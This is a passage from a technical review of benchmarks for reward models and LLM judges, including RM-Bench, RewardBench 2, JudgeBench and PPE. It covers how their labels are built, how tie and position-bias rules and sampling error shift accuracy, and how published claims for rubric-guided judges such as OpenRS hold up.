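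Pairs of answers from one model are also unusually hard for that model to judge. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, but that drop suggests Claude's pairs were probably also harder in general.

The other part of PPE, PPE Correctness, uses the same idea on a larger scale. Frick and colleagues had four models answer questions from five established benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction-following. Each of the 2,555 prompts has 32 responses from a single model, and the source benchmark's own checker marked each response right or wrong. To test judges that compare two responses, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more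 than 90% of the responses were right, partly because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly after nonsensical reasoning, and the checker would still mark it right.

### RM-Bench: planted errors and nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate a judge's sensitivity to content from its preference for style. In one example, the correct response says that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. A second response is identical except that it says "entanglement", which is wrong. A third makes the same error but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A scalar reward model gave them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longest response scored highest.

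RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 on chat, 441 on safety, 529 on maths and 228 on code. (These counts come from the paper's statistics table, but its text gives 183 chat prompts.) For chat, Yantao Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a good answer, then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training, to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked that the good answer was right and the bad one wrong. For maths and code, the team sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used known answers or unit tests to find one right and one wrong response, so these errors arose naturally. The safety part has 284 harmful requests, where the judge should prefer a refusal, and 157 harmless ones, where it should prefer an answer.

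Each response then appears in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's normal output, which is detailed and uses Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. For the second, GPT-4o removes the formatting but keeps the content. For the third, it writes a short summary of the response. Pairing each style of the chosen response with each style of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

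The comparisons form a grid of nine cells. In the three "normal" cells, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" cells, the chosen response is more elaborate, so a preference for length or formatting helps the judge pick it. In the three "hard" cells, the rejected response is more elaborate, so the same preference favors the wrong response.

Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 point for being correct, plus 0 points if it is short, 2 if it is detailed, or 4 if it is detailed and uses Markdown. The chosen response then scores 1, 3 or 5 depending on its style, and the rejected response scores 0, 2 or 4. The grid shows the chosen score minus the rejected score, so the judge is right wherever the number is positive.

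| | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | +1 (normal) | −1 (hard) | −3 (hard) |
| **Chosen: detailed** | +3 (easy) | +1 (normal) | −1 (hard) |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | +5 (easy) | +3 (easy) | +1 (normal) |

This judge can always identify the correct response, and it gets every normal and easy cell right. But it fails all three hard cells because the points for style outweigh the point for correctness, so its average is 6 out of 9, or 67%. A judge that scored only style would get 100% on easy, 0% on hard and, by guessing, 50% on normal, for an average of 50%. Style alone can therefore produce a perfect easy score, but it can't raise the average above chance.

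Real scorers showed a milder version of the same pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on easy and 69.4% on hard. It seems to have scored shorter or plainer text higher, which would also be a style bias, despite its high score on hard.

The control for style isn't perfect. In the chat part, rejected responses in both detailed styles are about 16% longer than the chosen ones, probably because the planted errors added text. This slightly disadvantages a judge that favours length, even in two of the normal chat cells.

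### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished and from real users. Outside the Ties subset, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. People wrote some of the responses, and the rest come from 20 models.

| Subset | Prompts | What makes a response better | How Malik and colleagues checked the labels |
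|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree, plus spot checks by people |
| Precise IF | 160 | It obeys one exact instruction | Code, then people |
| Math | 183 | Its answer is correct | Majority vote among model answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses an unsuitable request | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt as written | People checked the method, but not every item |
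| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers | People |

One Precise IF (precise instruction-following) prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All the responses explain the Greek word reasonably well, but only one has the emojis in the right places. The judge has to check every sentence and choose that response, even if another is better worded.

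Focus tests whether the judge prefers a response that answers the actual question. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten versions become the bad responses. These could be good answers to the rewritten prompts, but they don't properly answer the original. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, for example, the bad responses cover its effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion.

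Judging factuality requires more knowledge. One bad response about cricket, for example, includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" among otherwise sensible sentences. Some false responses are natural mistakes, while others come from models instructed to make subtle errors.

In the Safety subset, each prompt has one response that refuses and three that comply. If this holds throughout, a judge that always chose the refusal would score close to 100%, but would fail on the harmless prompts in RewardBench and RM-Bench. The labels also reflect a policy about what to refuse. For a prompt about building a homemade tattoo gun, the response labeled correct declines because of the health risks. Some readers would rather have the instructions with a warning about infection. Malik and colleagues tried to keep to cases with little disagreement, but this one seems debatable.

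Ties covers questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge should rank every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. In reinforcement learning, a strong preference for red could teach a model to answer "red" every time. The subset's score combines both requirements, so it isn't plain accuracy.

### Constraint checks and instruction-following pairs

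Precise IF and PPE-IFEval, the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, both use code to check constraints. These checks don't measure the quality of the text, so Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't spoiled the chosen response.

Tianci Liu and colleagues, who built Rubric-RM, wanted more tests of this kind. FollowBench and InfoBench measure how well a model follows instructions, but they have no pairs to judge. So the team sampled two responses to each prompt from the same model, Qwen-3-8B or Qwen-3-14B, with one meeting all the constraints and the other breaking some. If a prompt asks for a product description in three sentences that mentions the battery and avoids technical terms, the chosen response could be a plain description that does all this, and the rejected response a livelier one that runs to four sentences.

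The constraint pairs suit rubrics because a checklist determines the label. If Rubric-RM's hard rules restate the prompt's demands correctly, they contain the conditions that decided the label, and the judge only has to check them. It rarely has to weigh one quality against another, because the chosen response breaks no rule. In Chatbot Arena, where the label is a user's vote, a rubric can list insight and detail as criteria, but the judge still has to decide which matters more to that user. A high score on the constraint pairs shows that a judge checks requirements well, but it may not predict how well the judge handles matters of taste.

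Even on these pairs, a rubric written in advance doesn't always give the best result. In Tianci Liu and colleagues' tests, Rubric-RM-8B scored 76.1% on FollowBench, while the larger RM-R1-14B reached 84.0% or 89.9%, depending on its backbone.

Two benchmarks are called IFBench. Malik and colleagues took the constraints for Precise IF from the one by Pyatkin and colleagues. Tianci Liu and colleagues report judge scores on the one by Peng and colleagues.

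### Why the same accuracy means different things

The table compares the formats of the main benchmarks. The chance level is for a judge that makes one random choice per item. The rules for handling ties and swapping the order of responses can change this level, especially on JudgeBench.

| Benchmark | Size and format | Source of responses | Source of labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Many models, some people | Mixed, verified by people | 50% |
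| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | 20 models, some people | Different for each subset | 25%, except Ties |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Mostly GPT-4o | Planted errors, answer checks, refusal rules | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | GPT-4o | Verified correctness | 50% |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | 20 models | Votes by users | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Four models | Automatic checks | 50% on pairs |
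| RMB | Pairs and longer lists | Models | A language-model judge | 50% on pairs |
| HelpSteer3 | Pairs | Models | Human annotators | 50% |

An accuracy of 75% is halfway between chance and a perfect score on pairs, where chance is 50%, but two thirds of the way on RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. The task is also harder with four responses. A judge that prefers the good response to any single bad one 90% of the time would rank it above all three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues found that leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and some of that gap probably comes from the four-response format alone.

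Favoring longer responses can also help a judge on one dataset and hurt it on another. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response tended to be the preferred one in Nectar, a preference dataset, but the worse one in the PPE Correctness data. Frick and colleagues' own results include a "naive verbosity" baseline, which presumably picks the longer response. It chose the correct program in only 31% of the coding pairs, so a judge can look competent at code by favoring short responses. Always picking the shorter one would then have scored about 69%, level with or above 14 of the 15 other entries in their comparison, which included Claude 3.5 with two different prompts.

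Overall rankings still tend to agree across benchmarks. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own scorers on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. The correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, and the human votes in PPE usually agreed least with the rest. But these scorers were closely related and differed widely in quality, and almost any sensible test can separate a good scorer from a bad one. The correlations are weaker evidence about whether two strong judges of different kinds would rank in the same order on each benchmark.

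### How much room is left

The next table gives the highest scores reported in the benchmark papers, in *OpenRubrics*, and in *Open Rubric System*. The tests differ in how they handle response order and ties, and several of the judges are old models.

| Set | Highest score (%) | Judge | Year of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 99.4 | FsfairX, a scorer | 2024 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 97.3 | ArmoRM, a scorer | 2024 |
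| RewardBench 2, average | 90.7 | OpenRS | 2026 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 98.4 | Skywork-Reward-V2, a scorer | 2025 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 66.3 | Skywork-Reward-V2, a scorer | 2025 |
| RM-Bench, average | 70.1 | Skywork-Reward, a scorer | 2024 |
| JudgeBench | 91.6 | OpenRS | 2026 |
| PPE Correctness, average | 69 | Athene-RM-70B, a scorer | 2024 |
| PPE-IFEval | 70.8 | Rubric-RM, majority of five verdicts | 2026 |
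| HelpSteer3 | 74.8 | RM-R1-14B | 2026 |

Top scores on RewardBench's Chat and Reasoning sections were nearly at the maximum two years ago, so these sections can hardly separate good judges any more. JudgeBench scores have also climbed quickly toward the maximum. The best result in Tan and colleagues' tests was 80.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, while OpenRS scores 91.6%. At that level, OpenRS gets about 29 of the 350 pairs wrong, so a few chance verdicts can reverse a close ranking. The coding part has only 42 pairs, each worth 2.4 points.

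Average scores on RewardBench 2 hide large differences between categories. The highest-scoring model that Malik and colleagues tested came close to the maximum on Focus and Safety but got only two thirds of Precise IF right. A new judge can therefore improve much more on Precise IF than on the other two.

The scores for RM-Bench and PPE Correctness come from 2024 scorers and show little about what current models can do. In 2026, Cao and colleagues reported near-perfect agreement with the RM-Bench labels for several judges, but they used each judge's answers on the 87 attributes instead of an overall verdict, and learned from part of the labels how much weight to give each attribute. They attribute the result to clear style differences in their RM-Bench pairs. Style shouldn't predict the labels in the full grid, because each style appears equally often among preferred and rejected responses.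 Their sample probably contained more of some cells than others, in which case their result can't be compared with a standard RM-Bench average.

### Label errors and overlap with training data

Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect judge can reach. If a share e of the labels on a set of pairs is wrong, and a judge is truly right with probability q, its expected score is:

measured accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

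On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, a perfect judge would score 95%. A judge that is right 95% of the time would score 90.5%, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors. When the best judges score 90% or more, it matters whether the label error rate is 1% or 8%.

The accuracy limit is lower when preferences are a matter of taste. Lambert and colleagues cite a ceiling of 60% to 70% for older sets of human preferences, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data, because the annotators disagreed with each other. RewardBench includes some of these sets as an optional fifth section at half weight, and the leading scorers averaged about 75% on it. If HelpSteer3 has a similar amount of disagreement, 74.8% could already be close to the limit.

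Automatic checks make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues noticed that their checker sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, so they had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers as well and dropped every response on which the two disagreed. This removes many bad labels, but not those where both checkers made the same mistake. In RewardBench 2, people checked every item in Precise IF, Math and Safety, but not in Factuality and Focus, which together make up 52% of the prompts. If both checking models overlook an error in a Factuality response, the benchmark would treat that false response as the chosen one.

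Overlap with training data can also raise scores. Tan and colleagues suspect that it explains the 97% score on RewardBench's Reasoning section, because many developers train scorers on PRM800k, the source of the section's maths pairs. This is plausible, but they did not test it. RM-Bench shares many prompts with RewardBench, although its responses are new. PPE Correctness reuses well-known benchmarks, so a judge may have been trained on the questions and their answers. PPE Preference is easier to renew because Frick and colleagues can collect new votes at any time.

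Malik and colleagues checked most carefully for overlap, comparing their prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks and finding none. Still, training data can resemble a test without sharing any of its items. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on Focus when they trained it on the Tulu preference collection and 93.7% when they used the Skywork collection. On Factuality, Tulu gave the higher score, 74.3% against 62.9% for Skywork. The Skywork data may contain more pairs in which the worse response is off topic, which would have trained the model for what Focus tests.

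The same concern applies to Rubric-RM on the constraint sets, because automatic checks also decided the labels in Synthetic-IF, which is part of its training data. Responses in PPE-IFEval and Precise IF are labeled the same way, and the pairs from FollowBench and InfoBench are labeled by a very similar rule. Even if the prompts all differ, Rubric-RM had already learned much the same criterion for choosing the better response.

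## How are scorers and pairwise judges scored on the same benchmark?

Scorers and pairwise judges return different outputs, so a benchmark needs a rule for marking each kind right or wrong. In RM-Bench, Yantao Liu and colleagues count a scorer as correct on a pair if it gives the chosen response a strictly higher number. An exact tie would be an error, but ties hardly ever occur between numbers with many decimals. A pairwise judge returns "A" or "B", and its answer can depend on which response came first. Researchers have to decide whether to run one order or both, and what to do when the two verdicts conflict. These choices can easily move a judge's accuracy by ten points.

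### Position bias

Take an invented judge and 100 pairs. In either order, it picks the better response on 60 pairs and the worse one on 10. On the other 30, it picks whichever response comes first. Its accuracy depends on the rule:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One order, better response always first | 90% |
| One order, better response always second | 60% |
| One random order per pair | 75% on average |
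| Both orders, averaged | 75% |
| Both orders must be right | 60% |
| Both orders, conflicting pairs dropped | 86% (60 of 70) |

Showing the judge the two responses in a fixed order is the worst choice, because position bias then directly affects the score. A random order gives the same result on average as running both orders, with half as many judge calls but some added random variation.

The last two rules treat scorers and pairwise judges differently. A scorer that reads each response alone has no position bias, so random scores get 50% under every rule, while a judge that guesses at random gets only 25% if it must be right in both orders. Dropping pairs where the judge's two verdicts conflict favors the judge instead, because it removes the pairs the judge can't decide.

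Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They tested 13 judges against programmers' preferences on three tasks (completing code, editing it on instruction, and chatting about it), with about 500 pairs per task. They report accuracy overall and on only the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the two responses were swapped. They don't say how the overall figure treats conflicting verdicts. But one judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called Atla Selene 1 Mini, has an overall accuracy of 19.0% on a choice between two responses, which makes sense only if conflicts or unreadable verdicts count as errors. Its accuracy on the pairs with consistent verdicts is 63.8%. Across the 11 language-model judges, the gap between the two figures ranges from 8 to 45 percentage points.

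A judge's overall score and its score on consistent pairs are enough to estimate its average over both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.6% overall on code completion and 68.1% on consistent pairs, so about 82% of its verdicts were consistent (55.6 / 68.1). Half credit for the other 18% adds about 9.2 points, which gives an estimate of 64.8%. The table compares Claude with GRM-Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter scorer, and its third column contains estimates of this kind.

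| Task | Claude, both orders must be right (%) | Claude, both orders averaged (%) | Claude, conflicts dropped (%) | GRM-Gemma-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 60.8 |
| Code edits | 38.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 45.8 |
| Chat about code | 52.4 | 61.8 | 64.5 | 53.4 |

Claude loses to the small scorer on all three tasks under the strict rule but beats it on all three under the other two rules. Averaging seems the fairest rule because it keeps every pair and gives scorers and pairwise judges the same chance level. Dropping conflicts limits Claude's score to the pairs it could decide, which are probably easier, while the scorer's score covers every pair.

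Mittal and colleagues use different scoring rules for their main claims. They use the consistent pairs to report that the best judges are only 6 to 18 points above chance, and the strict scores to report that human raters beat the best judge on code completion by 22.5 points. Measured against Claude's 68.1%, the human lead would be 15.2 points.

### One good response against three

On a RewardBench 2 item with one good response and three bad ones, a scorer scores all four responses and is correct if the good one gets the highest score. A pairwise judge doesn't produce individual scores, so it may have to compare the good response with each bad one and choose the good one all three times.

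With random guessing, the results are very different:

| Rule | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Highest of four random scores | 25% |
| Three coin flips, one for each comparison | 12.5% |
| Six coin flips, both orders right each time | 1.6% |

A scorer that assigns random scores ranks the good response above all three bad ones with probability 1/4, while a judge that flips an independent coin for each comparison does so with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The scorer's chance is higher because it uses the same score for the good response in all three comparisons. The good response beats the first bad one half the time. If it does, its score is probably high, so it beats the second with probability 2/3. If it beats both, it beats the third with probability 3/4, which gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

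Part of this advantage remains for good judges. Suppose the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, and a scorer gets 90% of single pairs right. It puts the good response on top about 78% of the time, compared with 73% for a pairwise judge with the same accuracy and independent errors. If the judge had to be right in both orders, and its errors were still independent, it would succeed 53% of the time. Real errors aren't independent (a judge that misses a false date in one comparison may well miss it in the next), so the actual gap should be smaller.

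Researchers can also avoid the three comparisons. Malik and colleagues tested language-model judges once by showing all four responses and asking for the best, and once by asking for a separate rating of each. They report the better result for each model, which slightly favours language models because scorers get only one attempt. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reusable instructions for judges, also defines the task as a choice from the whole set. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of a judge that had to choose the correct response in three separate comparisons.

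### How OpenRS counts ties

On JudgeBench and PPE, Jia and colleagues record OpenRS's verdict on each pair, or a tie if the verdicts in the two orders differ. On RewardBench 2, the good response wins the item if it beats all three bad ones, loses if any of them beats it, and ties otherwise. On RM-Bench, they judge all nine combinations of styles in both orders, which takes 18 judgments per prompt, while a scorer needs six scores.

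The RewardBench 2 rule doesn't fit the Ties subset because the official score there depends partly on the margins between scores, and a pairwise judge doesn't produce those margins. Jia and colleagues report 83.9% on Ties for their smallest judge without explaining how they converted its pairwise judgments into a Ties score.

The OpenRS paper doesn't state how it counts ties when computing accuracy, but its figures show that they can't count as errors. With the 235-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS scores 82.3% on the Chinese part of PPE Preference and returns a tie on 20.1% of the pairs. These add up to 102.4%, and the total couldn't exceed 100% if ties were errors.

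Jia and colleagues most likely drop ties from the count. Half credit for ties is also unlikely. The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, scores 92.4% on RM-Bench with 15.1% ties. If each tie earned half a point, the highest possible score would be 92.45%, so this judge would have made almost no outright mistakes. Counting ties as correct would fit the arithmetic, but a judge that always picked the first response would then score 100%.

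If so, other rules would give noticeably lower scores. The table gives estimates of those scores for the 235-billion-parameter judge. It also includes the best scorer in their comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the 8-billion-parameter Llama version).

| Benchmark | OpenRS as reported (%) | Ties (%) | OpenRS, half credit for ties (%) | OpenRS, ties as errors (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
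| RewardBench 2 | 90.7 | 10.6 | 86.4 | 81.1 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference, Chinese | 82.3 | 20.1 | 75.8 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| RM-Bench | 93.0 | 7.4 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 91.6 | 6.3 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 |

With half credit for ties, OpenRS falls behind the scorer on the Chinese pairs and on RM-Bench, and its average lead over the four benchmarks shrinks from about 5 points to about 1. Only its lead on JudgeBench stays large under every rule. These estimates are rough because the RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench scores are averages over sections, and the tie rates may not be averaged that way. Half credit is generous on RewardBench 2, where an undecided item may need two or three more wins.

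The tie rule also affects two findings from Jia and colleagues' own tests. On the Chinese pairs, the pairwise version of OpenRS beat the pointwise one by 6.1 points. With half credit for ties, the pairwise version would score about 75.8%, about level with the pointwise version's 76.2%, unless the pointwise version also had many ties. Jia and colleagues also say that the 8-billion-parameter judge essentially matches the large one on RM-Bench, with 92.4% against 93.0%. But the smaller judge has twice as many ties, and half credit widens the gap from 0.6 points to 3.8.

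Jia and colleagues defend ties as useful in reinforcement learning, where the training procedure can skip pairs the judge can't separate. On that view, accuracy on the decided pairs is a reasonable measure. But ties were much more common in training than on the benchmarks, rising from about 30% of pairs to 45%, so the judge decided only slightly more than half of them. A scorer could also skip pairs, for example by dropping the 20% with the smallest gaps between its scores, and its accuracy could be computed on the rest. Jia and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results compare a judge that can skip pairs with a scorer that has to decide every pair.

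### Label flags in the Chinese votes

Jia and colleagues also flagged "obvious label errors" in the Chinese part of PPE Preference by cross-checking the labels with several strong LLM judges and then having people review them. They don't report in the paper how many pairs they flagged or whether those pairs still count towards the score.

If they removed the flagged pairs, this probably favoured LLM judges. Suppose OpenRS and a scorer each agree with 960 of 1,200 votes, or 80%. The LLM judges then find 36 votes they consider wrong, and reviewers accept all of them. OpenRS, itself an LLM judge, had disagreed with all 36 votes, while the scorer had agreed with half. After removal, OpenRS scores 960 out of 1,164, or 82.5%, and the scorer 942 out of 1,164, or 80.9%. A gap of 1.6 points has appeared between two judges that were level. (All these numbers are invented.)

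Human review should limit the effect if reviewers accept only clear errors, such as a vote for an answer with a wrong sum. It can't remove the effect, because nobody has a reason to review pairs where the vote and the LLM judges share a mistake. Calling a vote on taste an "error" is also awkward, since a user who chose the shorter, less complete answer may have preferred it. Jia and colleagues have released their preference data, so others can compare scores with and without the flagged pairs.

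### Sampling error

Even with identical rules, a score depends on which prompts happen to be in the benchmark. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary across different samples of similar prompts. For an accuracy p on n independent prompts, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Yue and colleagues confirm that RM-Bench's chat part has 129 prompts. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 129), or about 4.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 57% to 73%.

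Each Chat prompt has nine comparisons, 1,161 in all, that test the same fact in different styles, so a judge that gets the fact wrong can fail several of them together. The standard error is therefore somewhere between 1.4 points, which treats all comparisons as independent, and 4.2 points, which counts each prompt once and is the cautious choice. Chat also makes up a quarter of the overall RM-Bench average with only a tenth of the prompts, so its noise has a disproportionate effect on that average.

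The standard error of the gap between two judges' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a gap less than twice its standard error is only weak evidence that the judges differ. The table applies this rule to some published gaps. Its last two rows compare the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 built on a DeepSeek model with the best earlier results that Chen and colleagues cite.

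| Comparison | Gap (points) | Approximate standard error | More than twice the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS and Skywork-Reward-V2, RM-Bench | 0.2 | 1.2 | No |
| OpenRS and Skywork-Reward-V2, Chinese PPE | 2.7 | 1.7 | No |
| OpenRS and Skywork-Reward-V2, RewardBench 2 | 6.6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| OpenRS and Skywork-Reward-V2, JudgeBench | 11.6 | 2.6 | Yes |
| RM-R1 and best earlier result, RM-Bench maths | 18.8 | 2.3 | Yes |
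| RM-R1 and best earlier result, RM-Bench code | 11.1 | 4.3 | Yes |

The RewardBench 2 gap passes this test but may not hold under a different tie rule. Giving ties half credit would cut it to about 2.3 points, while the JudgeBench gap would still be 9 points.

These errors are probably somewhat too large. Both judges in a comparison answer the same items, so a hard set lowers both scores and part of the noise cancels out. Calculating the exact error requires the verdicts on each item, which papers rarely publish. Errors are still large for small groups. For example, Mittal and colleagues' figure of 83.3% for human agreement on code completion comes from 30 examples and has a standard error of almost 7 points.

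### Why the same model gets different scores

Papers often report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and the differences can be larger than the sampling error. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scorer, gets 70.9% on RM-Bench in Chen and colleagues' paper. Jia and colleagues give 73.8% in their main table and 75.4% in a more detailed one. Random decoding can't explain this, because a scorer doesn't sample. Chen and colleagues reran models when the weights and prompts were public and otherwise copied published scores. Jia and colleagues mark their reruns with an asterisk, and INF-ORM's RM-Bench score has none, so they probably copied it, perhaps from two different places. Neither paper explains the differences, which could also come from a different input format or a different weighting of the four domains.

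The choice of which subsets to average can by itself change a ranking. Malik and colleagues average all six RewardBench 2 subsets, while Yue and colleagues leave out Ties and average five. In Malik and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 76.5% to 75.4%. Without Ties, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads by 77.0% to 75.0% on the same results.

It can be hard to trace why two papers report different scores for the same model, as with RM-R1. In the original paper, Chen and colleagues report 85.2% on RewardBench for the 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen, while Yue and colleagues report 76.8% in their rerun. For the version of the same size built on a DeepSeek model, the scores are 80.1% and 77.5%, respectively. The Qwen version therefore scores higher than the DeepSeek version in the original paper but slightly lower in the rerun.

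The 8-point gap probably doesn't come from the choice of test cases, because Yue and colleagues randomly picked the 100 cases they set aside from each of the four sections to develop their method. An unlucky run is also an unlikely explanation, since they averaged three runs. The weighting of the sections can't explain the gap either. The Qwen version's best section score in the rerun is 83.0%, so no weighted average of its section scores could reach 85.2%.

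The remaining possible causes are the prompt, the decoding settings and the way a program reads the verdict. The prompt is a plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues gave only the Qwen version instructions to sort tasks and write rubrics, so a rerun with generic instructions would lower its score more, and its score did fall further. The Qwen version's 83.0% on the easy Chat section also looks odd, because Qwen3-8B, which had no training as a judge, scored 94.4% in the same tests. But the prompt explanation is only a guess, since cut-off outputs or unreadable verdicts counted as errors could have the same effect.

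Comparisons against an RM-R1 baseline depend on which RM-R1 score is used. Untrained Qwen3-8B scores 82.4% on RewardBench in Yue and colleagues' tests. That is 5.6 points higher than the Qwen version of RM-R1 scored in their rerun, but 2.8 points lower than the score in the original RM-R1 paper.

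## Do rubric-guided judges beat scalar reward models?

OpenRS has the highest average in Jia and colleagues' own comparison, 89.4% over four benchmarks, against 84.3% for the best scalar reward model, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. But the OpenRS judge used for that result has 235 billion parameters and the Skywork model has 8 billion, so the five-point gap is weak evidence for rubrics. Jia and colleagues also ran OpenRS with five other language models, and those results are more useful.

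| Judge | Average (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Preference, Chinese (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.3 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| Scorer: Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 89.5 | 92.4 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-30B | 84.9 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| OpenRS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 78.1 | 85.6 |
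| OpenRS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 92.7 | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| OpenRS, gpt-oss-120b | 86.8 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | 89.4 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 82.3 | 90.7 |

The Llama scorer's four results average 84.1%, so the lead is 5.3 points, slightly more than the 5.1 that Jia and colleagues report. Eight older scorers in the same comparison average between 63.4% and 71.7%.

Only Qwen3-235B beats the Llama scorer on all four benchmarks. The other five judges beat it by 6 to 13 points on JudgeBench, but all score below it on the Chinese votes and RM-Bench. The DeepSeek models need more computation than Qwen3-235B and still score lower, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The guideline may suit Qwen3-235B best because the search for the guideline used that model as the grader.

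### The same backbone

Skywork-Reward-V2 also comes in a version built on Qwen3-8B, OpenRS's smallest judge. With the same backbone, the rubric judge averages 82.6% and the scalar model 77.6%. Jia and colleagues call this a controlled comparison and point to gains of 9.8 points on RM-Bench and 16.1 on JudgeBench. They don't mention in that passage that the judge trails the scalar model by 3.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.9 on the Chinese votes.

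The comparison is a fair test of method, but it uses the weaker of the two scorers. A developer who wants an 8-billion-parameter judge can pick the Llama scorer, which has a higher average than the small rubric judge. The two scorers come from the same series, but their averages differ by more than 6 points, so changing the scorer's backbone moved the average more than replacing the scorer with a rubric judge did.

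Jia and colleagues also write that the small judge far exceeds the strongest scorer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where they say the scorer gets 92.8% and 82.0%. In their table, however, the judge is 0.4 points behind the scorer on RM-Bench. The 82.0% on JudgeBench belongs to RationaleRM, a trained language-model judge. The best scorer there gets 80.0%, so the small judge's lead is larger than they imply.

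The averages hide much bigger differences within RewardBench 2:

| Subset | OpenRS, Qwen3-8B (%) | Scorer, Qwen3-8B (%) | Difference | OpenRS, Qwen3-235B (%) | Scorer, Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 80.3 | 79.8 | +0.5 | 97.0 | 84.6 |
| Precise IF | 26.9 | 49.1 | −22.2 | 73.5 | 66.2 |
| Math | 92.9 | 77.0 | +15.9 | 92.0 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 88.5 | 94.0 | −5.5 | 95.6 | 96.7 |
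| Focus | 54.2 | 96.4 | −42.2 | 86.8 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 83.9 | 72.9 | +11.0 | 99.0 | 81.2 |

The small judge, with 8 billion parameters, is excellent at maths but very poor at checking exact instructions, which is odd for a method meant to benefit from explicit criteria. A criterion such as "every sentence ends with an emoji" is easy to write, but the judge still has to check each sentence, and the small one apparently does this badly. The large judge does it much better and outperforms the scalar reward models.

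The Focus results are harder to explain. The worse responses in that subset answer a slightly different question from the one asked, and even the 235-billion-parameter judge is 11.6 points behind the Llama scorer. This may be because OpenRS starts from the differences between two responses, so it may compare them on detail or insight before it checks whether they answer the prompt. The scorers may also have had more suitable training data. Malik and colleagues found that training on the older Skywork data produced much higher Focus scores than training on another collection.

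There is also a problem with the small judge's figures. Its six subset scores average 71.1%, not the reported 75.1%, whereas the subset scores of the other five OpenRS judges match their overall results. If the subset scores are right, the small judge trails the Qwen scorer by 7.1 points on RewardBench 2, and its four-benchmark average drops to 81.6%. If the overall result is right, at least one subset score is wrong. It could plausibly be the Focus score, since a score of about 78% would bring the average to 75.1% and would be close to the 30-billion-parameter judge's 75.7%. The Precise IF score of 26.9% could also be wrong, but Jia and colleagues repeat it in their text.

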